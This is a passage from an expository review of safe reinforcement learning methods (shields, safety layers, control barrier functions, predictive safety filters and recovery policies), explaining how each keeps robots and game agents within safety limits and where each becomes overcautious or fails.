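With four ghosts, the shield kept Pac-Man alive long enough to collect many more dots, but he never cleared the maze. Jansen and colleagues explain that the ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround him, so the shield does not detect the trap in time. Treating the ghosts separately may have made this worse, since the safest way to escape one ghost can lead to another.

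When the agent stopped making progress, the researchers relaxed the shield until progress resumed, then restored the original threshold. This can free a stuck agent, but only by letting it take greater risks.

Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield piece by piece while the agent runs, rather than all in advance. As the agent moves between two decision points, their program analyses only the situations that could arise soon after the next one. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples before the other does, or to make the other crash. On an ordinary computer, looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the method sets no upper limit on it. If the analysis is not ready when the agent reaches a decision point, the agent needs a harmless alternative such as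 waiting, so a slow shield can stop a robot even when the way ahead is clear.

A simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield, against 54 for an agent trained and tested without it. But the only input to these agents was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded one could not detect an upcoming collision. The benefit was smaller for a neural network that received the whole map and had trained without a shield. It won 870 of 1,000 games without the shield and 913 with it. A network that had trained with the shield won 906 games with it and only 698 without it, so the shield, like the action mask in the strategy game, has to stay on after training.

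An overcautious shield could also make the snake lose games. In another experiment, a snake whose shield had a risk threshold of 1% scored slightly less during training than one with a threshold of 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was slight danger, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over a run. If every step may add a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps can reach 63%. In a power management test by Heck and colleagues, the shield that allows a fixed amount of extra risk blocked almost nothing. The agent had a 48% chance of failure, although the limit for the whole run was 1%.

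They prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce such a limit without sometimes blocking a safe policy. Suppose a robot is sent through the left or the right door with equal probability, and its total risk of crashing must not exceed 50%. Behind each door, it can drive carefully and never crash, or drive carelessly and always crash. A policy that is careless behind only one door has a 50% risk of crashing, which is within the limit. When the robot is behind the left door and about to drive carelessly, the shield has no record of what the robot would have done behind the right one. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that may have been safe. If it always allows carelessness behind either door, a robot that is careless behind both will always crash, which exceeds the limit.

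This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because the shield can then block carelessness behind both doors without interfering with any safe policy. This is why Alshiekh and colleagues could guarantee both safety and minimal interference.

Heck and colleagues' solution is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. Their shield starts with only the safest actions and adds riskier choices from records of the agent's behaviour, as long as the riskiest combination of allowed choices stays within the risk limit. On the slippery grid, a shield built this way while the agent was running allowed 94% of the agent's choices at a limit of 20%. The agent's own risk was 12.5%, so an ideal shield would have allowed them all. The share fell to 20% at a limit of 10%, and at a limit of 5% it was no better than the zero-risk shield's 2%.

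The order of the records also matters, because if the shield accepts a useless risk early, it can use up the allowance for a useful one. Building a permissive shield usually took tens of thousands of steps.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Heck and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities are known exactly, but engineers often have to estimate them from samples. If an action caused no accidents in ten trials, the obvious estimate of its risk is zero, and a shield based on that estimate would allow it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range of values that fit the data. At 95% confidence, ten trials without an accident are compatible with a risk of up to 31%. This upper limit falls to 3.6% after 100 such trials and to about 0.4% after 1,000. The paper's ranges are wider, because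 all of them have to be correct at the same time. The shield assumes the most dangerous probabilities within these ranges.

Their shield also gives the agent a risk budget. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current budget. In the two-door example, the agent could assign a budget of 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. It could then be careless on the left but not on the right. Heck and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply here, because the agent commits to these budgets before it reaches either door.

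Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy it accepts stays within the risk limit if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. They also prove that it is optimal for the model with ranges. For any policy that is safe under all probabilities in the ranges, the shield accepts one that earns at least as much reward, provided the program has computed the lowest achievable risks exactly.

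In the real environment, the worst-case assumption can still cost reward. If total rewards always lie between −B and B, then under some technical conditions the best shielded policy earns less than the best safe policy by at most

2B × ηH/(κ + ηH).

Here η is the largest error in the learned probabilities, and H is a limit on the average number of steps until the agent has either failed or become permanently safe. The safety margin κ is how far a cautious policy can stay below the permitted risk, even in the worst case. With H = 100 and κ = 0.1, an error of 0.0001 could cause a loss of up to 0.18B, and an error of 0.001 could cause a loss of up to B. A smaller margin raises the possible loss, so the guarantee is weakest for tasks that are hard to do safely.

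The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the robust shields kept the agents safer than necessary, and the agents earned less. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. As samples increased, the agents' rewards approached those earned with a shield that used the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards from the start, but they frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The safety figures are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes.

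More data can therefore remove this kind of caution, but it is hard to collect because the method samples every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator. On a real robot, those samples would include the accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent.

### Rules that change while the robot is moving

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule about where the robot must not drive. Computing a new shield each time could take too long, and preparing one in advance for every combination of obstacles is impractical. With 20 possible obstacles, there are more than a million combinations.

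Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combine the relevant ones as the robot moves. The combined shield first keeps only the actions that all of these shields allow. This can leave the robot with no action, for example when one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The method therefore removes such dead ends, then any actions that could lead to them, and repeats this until no dead ends remain.

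In simulated navigation, the robot never collided. Preparing the shields took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long as updating it.

To maintain this guarantee, the shield treats everything beyond the range of the sensors as unsafe, and the robot stays within the visible area until the program finds a new shield that covers its current position. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot will always have a safe action available, though that action may not bring it closer to its goal.

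## Correcting actions with a safety layer

The valve on the water tank is either open or closed, so its shield can only allow or block each setting. Most robots have motors that accept any command within a range, so a filter can change an unsafe command slightly instead of blocking it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced a safety layer that makes such corrections with a few lines of arithmetic. The layer needs only records of how the machine responded to past actions, not a formal model.

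### The smallest correction

The designer first picks one or more safety signals, which are measurable quantities that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. A neural network then estimates how sensitive each signal is to each part of the action. If c is the signal now, a is the action and g is the list of sensitivities in the current state, the predicted signal one step later is

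c + g · a.

The sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways, but for any given state the prediction is linear in the action, which keeps the later steps simple.

Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor one metre wide. The signal is its position across the corridor, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall, and the limit is 0.9. The robot is at 0.85, and the task policy proposes moving right at 1 metre per second and forward at 0.5, which is the action (1, 0.5). Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so each unit of rightward speed adds 0.1 to the signal and forward speed adds nothing. The sensitivities are therefore (0.1, 0), and the predicted signal is 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit.

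The layer looks for the action closest to the proposed action μ that keeps the predicted signal within the limit C:

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g · a ≤ C.

In this example, the actions that exactly meet the limit lie on a straight line. The shortest route from a point to a line is perpendicular to it, and here that is the direction of g. The correction therefore subtracts some multiple λ of g from the proposed action. Doing so lowers the predicted signal by λ(g · g), which has to equal the excess over the limit, so

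λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − C)/(g · g))

corrected action = μ − λg.

In the corridor, λ is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the corrected action is (1, 0.5) − 5 × (0.1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5). The robot moves right at half the proposed speed and forward at the full proposed speed. A filter that stopped the robot would have prevented the forward motion too.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the adjustable penalty weight in Lagrangian methods, but the layer computes it from scratch at every step. It is zero whenever the proposed action is safe.

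Some corrections slow the robot's progress more than others. Where the corridor narrows, moving forward also brings the robot closer to the right-hand wall. If the sensitivities there are (0.1, 0.05), the multiplier is 6 and the corrected action is (0.4, 0.2), so the robot loses more than half its forward speed. If the wall is straight ahead, the smallest correction that satisfies the safety constraint can stop the robot in front of it.

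### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one dimension or three, to keep it near a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Hitting a boundary ended the episode. The agent earned up to 1 point per step for keeping the ball near its target, but in the spaceship tasks it earned points only for reaching the target, which was worth 1,000.

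For each task, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and used them to train the sensitivity network, which needed only ten hidden units. They then trained task policies with and without the layer, using a standard method for continuous actions and ten random starting points for each.

The researchers also tried reward shaping, penalising the agent for coming near a boundary. The penalty was 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, and they tested six widths for the penalised border, from 0.08 to 0.23. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. The best width differed from task to task, with no clear trend to help a designer choose one. With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the evaluation episodes run throughout training.

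The layer also improved the task results. Agents with the layer learned fastest to follow the ball and earned the highest returns. On the spaceship tasks, they were the only ones to converge. Agents with neither the layer nor a penalty kept crashing before they could find the target, and each crash sent them back to the start. Agents trained with a shaping penalty did worse, and their returns were strongly negative. A ship that hovered in the middle of the corridor would have scored about zero, so these agents had not learned to stay away from the walls.

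The record of no violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes, each of which ended if the agent crossed a boundary. For a real machine, Dalal and colleagues suggest setting the boundary inside the true limit and switching to a conservative backup controller when the machine reaches that boundary.

The safety record also depends on a margin. The ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer was set to keep it between 0.1 and 0.9, which in three dimensions rules out almost half the space. Targets appeared only between 0.2 and 0.8, so the margin reduced the agent's performance little or not at all. It would have had a larger effect if some targets had been next to the walls.

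### What the formula assumes

The network has to predict well in the states the task policy visits, and average accuracy is a poor measure of this. Dalal and colleagues found that repeating one random action throughout each training episode improved the predictions but made the resulting layer work less well. They concluded that varied data mattered more than a low prediction error. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes the method as probabilistic, because a filter with a learned model can occasionally miss an unsafe action.

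A changing policy makes this worse. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a filter that adds a fixed margin to allow for errors in a learned model. The margin covered from 0.3% to 95% of the errors, depending on which trained policy was in control. An earlier version of the paper had reported no violations on a pole-balancing task, but after correcting the evaluation, the researchers found violations on about 14% of steps.

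The formula also assumes only one limit matters at a time. Suppose the robot is in a corner, at 0.85 in both directions, with a limit of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1 for each. If the task policy proposes (1, 0.8), the two multipliers are 5 and 3. The formula applies only the larger one and returns (0.5, 0.8), which would take the robot to 0.93 in the second direction. A general solver that handled both limits would return (0.5, 0.5). Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their own tasks. In a rudimentary test, they also merged two walls into a single signal, the distance to the nearer one, and got similar results.

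The most restrictive assumption is that a correction in the last step or two is early enough. If a robot is moving at 2 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop. A layer that looks a tenth of a second ahead would first intervene about 0.2 metres from the limit. The designer could add a margin of 2 metres, but that would also hold a slow robot 2 metres from every wall and keep it out of most corridors.

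Two recent methods replace the one-step prediction with a learned component that accounts for a longer period. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a network gives each state a score whose sign indicates whether the system is likely to stay safe over a set number of steps. The safety layer then makes the smallest change to the action that is consistent with that score. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second policy to set the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions in each state. In both methods, the corrections still depend on what the networks have learned.

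### Barrier functions

If engineers know how the robot moves, they can make it slow down in good time without learning anything. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a method for this with cars in mind. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In a simple case, it is the distance to the nearest wall. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies

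rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The distance may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly once it is small.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) also gives the condition for discrete time steps, h(next) ≥ ρh(now), with ρ between 0 and 1. After k steps, h is at least ρ^k times its starting value, so it cannot become negative. If ρ is 0.9, the robot may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step. If ρ is 0, the next state only has to be safe, which is all the original safety layer requires.

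When the robot sets its velocity directly, the condition limits its speed towards the wall to α times the distance. The table shows a robot that starts 2 metres away and always moves as fast as the filter allows.

| Rate α (per second) | Speed limit at 2 m | Time to get within 0.1 m | Braking needed at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 m/s | 6.0 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 2 m/s | 3.0 s | 2 m/s² |
| 2 | 4 m/s | 1.5 s | 8 m/s² |

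A low rate makes the robot move slowly towards places it could safely reach faster. A high rate avoids this unnecessary slowness but requires stronger brakes.

With a single barrier, the correction has the same form as the safety layer's, except that the slope of h replaces the learned sensitivities. Yang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Across 1,000 random layouts, an agent that used the filter in both training and testing succeeded in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 51.4% for an agent without it. The filter did not prevent progress, though this robot could change its velocity instantly.

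### When no correction exists

Real motors apply forces, which take time to change a robot's speed. Over a tenth of a second, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration moves a robot by only half a centimetre. The one-step formula doesn't limit the size of the corrected action, so to remove a predicted overshoot of 5 centimetres, it would change the acceleration by 10 m/s², which may be far more than the brakes can deliver.

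Engineers can handle inertia by applying the barrier condition twice, first to the distance d and then to the gap between the robot's speed v and its speed limit. With a rate of 1 both times, the rule becomes

acceleration towards the wall ≤ d − 2v.

At 2 metres from the wall, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s may accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and a robot moving at 1 m/s must not accelerate. At 2 m/s, it has to brake at 2 m/s². If it can brake at only 1 m/s², no action satisfies both the barrier condition and the braking limit, so the filter's optimisation problem is infeasible.

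Full braking would still just prevent a crash, because braking at 1 m/s² from 2 m/s stops the robot in exactly 2 metres. But when the solver finds no solution, it gives the robot no command, so the engineers have to decide in advance what should happen.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) proves that its filter keeps a simplified drone safe as long as the problem remains feasible, which tight acceleration limits can prevent. In its simulations, the drone's smallest clearances from obstacles were between 0 and 1 millimetre, which leaves little room for sensor errors or delays. A filter that changes actions as little as possible will often let the robot go right up to the safety limit.

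Engineers can sometimes check for infeasibility beforehand. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify regions where a solution exists and identify conflicts that no choice of the final rate can remove. The results cover systems with linear dynamics, which excludes most walking robots.

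### Barrier filters on real robots

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, added a barrier filter to already trained policies on two real machines. One was a robot arm whose policy had learned to reach for targets without any safety constraints. In ordinary use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filter kept the joint within its limit.

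The second robot was the Unitree H1, a humanoid. Its walking policy had been trained with a method that discourages violations by sometimes ending the episode when one occurs. The researchers tested two filters: one minimised the change in the motors' torque (turning force), and the other minimised the change in the joints' acceleration. The table shows violations per second on the real robot, over runs of about a minute.

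| Limit | No filter | Smallest change in torque | Smallest change in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version cut violations by 92%, but nearly all of that reduction was in violations of the torque limits, which a simple cap on torque would also have enforced. Violations of the velocity limits fell by about a quarter with one filter and rose with the other.

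In simulation, where the model matched the robot, both filters prevented every violation. The real humanoid's mass differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kilograms, and the researchers could correct this only approximately. They show that if such errors disturb a joint's acceleration by at most δ, the joint can exceed its velocity limit by at most δ/α. They also suspect that their estimates of outside forces lagged whenever a foot hit the ground.

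A filter enforces only the limits engineers specify. In a simulated test at high walking speed, unfiltered runs lasted a median of 2.59 seconds before the robot broke a joint limit or hit itself. With the torque filter, the median was 3.10 seconds, but every run ended in a fall because no constraint covered balance.

The filters failed to find a feasible solution only on uneven ground, at a rate of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. For these cases, the researchers tried damping the joints until a solution reappeared and, separately, passing on the policy's own command with a cap on torque. Median survival was 10 to 11 seconds with either response, and about the same with no filter.

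### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

A predictive safety filter deals with inertia and infeasibility together by approving an action only if it can find a safe plan that begins with it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe the method. At each step, a solver searches for a sequence of N actions that satisfies three conditions:

- the sequence starts as close as possible to the proposed action;
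- every predicted state and action stays within its limits;
- the last state lies in a terminal safe set, where a simple known controller can keep the system safe for ever.

For the robot in the corridor, the terminal safe set might consist of standing still in an alcove. The filter executes only the first action of the plan and then searches again from the new state.

If the solver finds no plan of N steps, the filter looks for a plan of N − 1 steps. At least one exists, because the remaining N − 1 steps of the previous plan lead to the terminal safe set. If the solver keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the horizon shrinks by one step each time until the system reaches the terminal safe set and the simple controller takes over. If the model is exact and there is a valid plan at the start, the system always has a safe action.

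A predictive filter can be less cautious than a barrier function. In the earlier example, the barrier rule forbids a robot moving at 1 m/s to accelerate when it is 2 metres from the wall. A predictive filter would allow it, because the robot needs only half a metre to stop.

A short planning horizon can make the robot overly cautious again, though. If a plan covers 2 seconds and must end at a standstill, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can never exceed about 2 m/s, even in an empty hall. A longer horizon allows higher speeds but takes more computation.

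Model errors make the filter even more cautious. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. To leave room for errors, the filter tightened the limits along each plan, with their settings by 2% one step ahead and about 20% ten steps ahead, and shrank the terminal safe set at step twenty by 38%. The pendulum still reached the top after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

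Even small errors can leave the solver without a plan if the tightening does not cover them. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that penalises exceeding the limits instead of forbidding it, so it always has a solution. This solution steers the system back to states from which the original filter can find a plan.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of neural networks as the safety filter's model, because models derived from physics require a lot of prior knowledge and Gaussian processes, a common statistical alternative, cope poorly with large amounts of data. The filter plans only through states and actions for which the networks' predictions agree closely enough. At first, this keeps the agent near the states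 and actions of a trusted starting controller, but the permitted region grows as more data comes in. In tests of a simplified version, agents explored much more safely than with earlier neural-network filters and performed about as well as a standard learner without a filter.

Engineers are now applying predictive filters to heavy machines. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a learned policy steered a real loader along three paths, straying up to 1.91 metres from them. The researchers then developed three predictive filters for it. The filters' guarantee holds only up to the planning horizon.

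*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) trains the filter in advance, so that each correction takes about 3 milliseconds. In one test, a human driver tried to race a real car around an oval track. The filter let the car accelerate on the straights, then cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres as the car entered the turns. Near the edge of the track, it changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees).

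### When the smallest change is a poor choice

A small change to an action can have a large effect on the task. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one and replacing it with a simpler substitute, such as a random safe action or a failsafe controller's command. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all the methods prevented violations, but the simpler substitutes performed best on average across five training algorithms.

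Choosing the closest safe action can also miss a better option. Suppose a task policy rates passing a cart on the left only slightly above passing it on the right. If someone blocks the left side, the smallest change may be to slow down behind the cart, even though the right side is clear. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) therefore compares safe plans with the policy's whole range of preferences instead of a single proposed action.

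*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) shows that a layer can satisfy its constraint and still stop the robot. The layer keeps a drone's acceleration inside an ellipse, so correcting it in one direction can affect how much acceleration is available in another. In one set of flights, about two thirds of the policy's proposed accelerations fell outside the ellipse, and the layer corrected all of them.

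On one narrow bend, a policy trained with the layer kept enough forward acceleration to get through, but when the layer was added only at deployment, the drone stopped before the turn. In another maze, adding the layer to a policy that would have hit a wall let the drone reach its goal. Across 72 narrow mazes, however, adding the layer reduced the number of flights that reached the goal. There were few crashes to prevent in these mazes, because even the policy with the least training data hit a wall in only 18 of 1,296 flights without the layer.

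## Learning a recovery policy

A robot that has driven into a gap between two carts may have to reverse for several steps before it can go on. A safety layer cannot plan this manoeuvre because it corrects one action at a time. A predictive filter can, but it needs a model of how the robot moves. A recovery policy learns the manoeuvre from experience, and another learned component, the safety critic, determines when the robot needs it.

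### From resetting to recovering

Training a robot usually requires a person to put the robot and its objects back in place after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do this. The reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go from a given state. When the estimate drops too low, the robot abandons its attempt and resets before it enters a state it cannot return from. In their experiments, this led to far fewer manual resets and fewer irreversible actions.

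Under this rule, a robot avoids any state from which it cannot get back to the start, even if that state is harmless. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that going all the way back to the start can be impractical or inefficient, so their method, Recovery RL, only returns the robot to a nearby safe state. A robot that meets a cart halfway down the corridor would back up a metre instead of returning to the entrance.

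The safety critic in Recovery RL comes from *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which introduced Safety Q-Functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). SQRL trains a critic in advance and uses it to restrict the agent's actions while the agent learns new tasks. In the version Thananjeyan and colleagues tested, the agent keeps drawing actions from its task policy until the critic accepts one. This works only if the task policy sometimes produces a safe action. If the policy has never learned to reverse, drawing again is unlikely to get the robot out of the gap.

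### The safety critic and the switching rule

The critic in Recovery RL estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. Its estimate for action a in state s should satisfy

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and E is the average over possible next states and actions. A violation ends the episode, so the second term disappears when c is 1. The risk discount γ_risk lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the discount on rewards. If a crash is certain in exactly k steps, the estimate is γ_risk^k. With a risk discount of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 one step before the crash and about 0.33 five steps before it.

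The critic is a neural network. For each recorded step, the training algorithm calculates the right-hand side of the equation with a slowly updated copy of the network, then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the result. The researchers trained two critics and used the higher of their estimates, because underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The designer also sets a threshold, ε_risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the agent executes it if the critic's estimate is at most ε_risk. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.

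The recovery policy learns to minimise the critic's estimate of risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions. The model-free version is a network trained to choose actions that the critic rates as less risky. The model-based version learns to predict the next states and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk over the next 5 to 15 steps. It executes the first action and then searches again.

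Before the agent starts its task, the researchers train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with blocks, they guided a gripper towards its target and added random movements once it was close, so that it sometimes knocked a block over. Only 363 of the 20,000 steps recorded for that task showed a violation. The records do not have to show anyone completing the task, but somebody has to cause the violations. These are not included in the violation counts from the later training.

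### One step with invented numbers

Suppose the risk discount is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. The robot is one metre behind a cart, and the task policy proposes driving forward. The critic estimates a risk of 0.45 for this action, so the recovery policy takes over and reverses, which has an estimated risk of 0.10. The robot hits nothing and receives a reward of −0.1 for moving backwards. The critic estimates a risk of 0.05 for the next state and action.

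The algorithm stores this step in two different forms:

| Used to train | State | Recorded action | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | One metre behind the cart | Forward | Reward −0.1, robot now further back |
| Critic and recovery policy | One metre behind the cart | Reverse | No violation, robot now further back |

The critic's new target for reversing is 0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so training lowers the estimate from 0.10 towards 0.04.

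When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the task policy's record contains the action it proposed instead of the one the robot executed. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling. The task policy learns that proposing to drive forward in this state brings a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the robot further back. If the record contained "reverse", the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep repeating it. Later researchers have proposed other ways to record overridden steps.

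The critic, however, learns only from executed actions, so this step gives it no new evidence about driving forward. If the cart was about to move away, the risk estimate of 0.45 was too high, but the override prevented the action that could have corrected it. This is the hot stove effect again, now in the critic, with overrides leaving an overestimated risk in place. The recorded examples or experience in similar states may still correct the error, but the procedure does not seek out that evidence.

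### How Recovery RL was tested

Thananjeyan and colleagues used six simulated tasks. In three of them, a point had to reach a goal on a plane without hitting obstacles or walls. A fourth was a maze that the agent saw only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling it or its neighbours, and in one of these, another arm kept sweeping through the workspace. The researchers also used a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

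They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five safe-learning methods:

- a fixed penalty for each violation;
- a Lagrangian method that penalises the critic's estimate;
- a version of the Lagrangian method whose weight shrinks to zero;
- a method that subtracts a multiple of the critic's estimate from the reward;
- SQRL, which here combined the Lagrangian method with the redrawing of risky actions.

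All the safe methods except the fixed penalty started with a critic trained on the same records, so the comparison mostly tests how each method uses the critic.

The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. The researchers ran each method ten times on the simulated tasks, and Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On the surgical robot, they ran each method three times and compared Recovery RL with only the unconstrained learner and the Lagrangian method. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the better of the two.

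This is good evidence about safety but weak evidence about freezing, because the score can rise tenfold without any more successes. The earlier methods tended to complete the tasks about as often as Recovery RL, with many more violations, so most of them had not frozen. With model-based recovery, Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations on the simpler block task, but with the sweeping arm, another method succeeded more often.

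On the surgical robot, the unconstrained learner never made progress from the harder of two starting positions. Each collision ended the attempt, so an agent that kept colliding had little chance to learn the rest of the route. The learner received no penalty for collisions, so a penalty cannot explain the failure.

The best fixed penalty again varied between tasks, from 20 in the image maze to 3,000 in one navigation task. On the simpler block task, Recovery RL was less sensitive to its threshold than the penalty methods were to their penalty weights.

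On the same block task, the method performed much worse without training on recorded violations. Stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task reduced performance less, and the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded, even though it had the same kind of critic and recovery policy. A filter can therefore prevent progress simply because the task policy does not learn from being overridden.

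### Late alarms and false alarms

The model-free recovery policy did poorly on both block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that the model-based version is less affected by errors in the critic because it plans several steps ahead.

They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened. The table lists the results alongside the settings they used. The warning time, calculated from those settings, is the largest number of steps before an inevitable crash at which an accurate critic's estimate would exceed the threshold.

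| Task | Recovery policy | Risk discount | Threshold | Warning time | Violations with recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Model-based | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 86% |
| Blocks | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 98% |
| Blocks with sweeping arm | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 27% |
| Image maze | Model-based | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 58% |
| Surgical robot | Model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

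In nearly all the violations in the maze and the simpler block task, the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Some of these warnings may have come too late. In all the violations on the surgical robot, the critic had failed to detect the danger. The researchers suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn.

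Raising the risk discount gives earlier warnings. With the maze's threshold of 0.15, a discount of 0.95 would extend the warning time from 2 steps to 36. But in a small maze, a clumsy agent may hit a wall within 36 steps from almost anywhere. When the researchers mapped the critic's estimates, they found that too high a discount raised the estimated risk over such a wide area that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. A filter with such a critic would keep sending the robot into recovery from harmless places. Removing the penalty from the task reward would not help, because the excess caution would come from the critic.

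### Whose behaviour the critic predicts

The critic in Recovery RL predicts what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, following the task policy unless the critic blocks an action. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) argues that this can block actions unnecessarily. Suppose driving forward leads to a crash 40% of the time if the agent then behaves as usual, but only 2% if it then behaves as safely as possible. With a risk threshold of 30%, Recovery RL blocks the action, even though a good recovery policy could still prevent nearly all the crashes.

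Goodall and Belardinelli train a backup policy only to avoid violations, and estimate the risk of taking the proposed action once and following the backup policy from then on. As the backup policy improves, the filter permits more actions. They also prove that the total risk of a run stays within its limit if the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state, the risk estimates are correct, and the limits for the individual steps add up to no more than the limit for the run. Dividing a 1% limit evenly over 100 steps would leave only 0.01% for each step, which they consider too conservative in most cases. They suggest deducting from the run's limit only the risk of a violation at the current step, and carrying the rest forward.

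In tests on small grid worlds and control tasks, the method met its safety target in almost every case. The comparison methods, including Recovery RL, varied more in safety and often earned less reward when they did meet the target.

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained a critic that does not depend on the task policy, so the same filter can guard any task policy. The critic learns from a safety reward that grows with the distance from danger. The penalty for entering an unsafe state grows with the time elapsed in the episode, to offset discounting. In theory, a value of zero separates states from which the system can still avoid danger from those where it cannot. A learned critic is never exact, so they raised the threshold above zero, which makes the filter safer and more conservative. They tested it on two simulated systems and a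 real soft robotic limb.

### When the critic has too little evidence

A critic can also give confident but wrong risk estimates in situations it was not trained on. *Learning to be Safe* left this problem for future work. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses it with a critic that estimates both the risk and the uncertainty of that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high.

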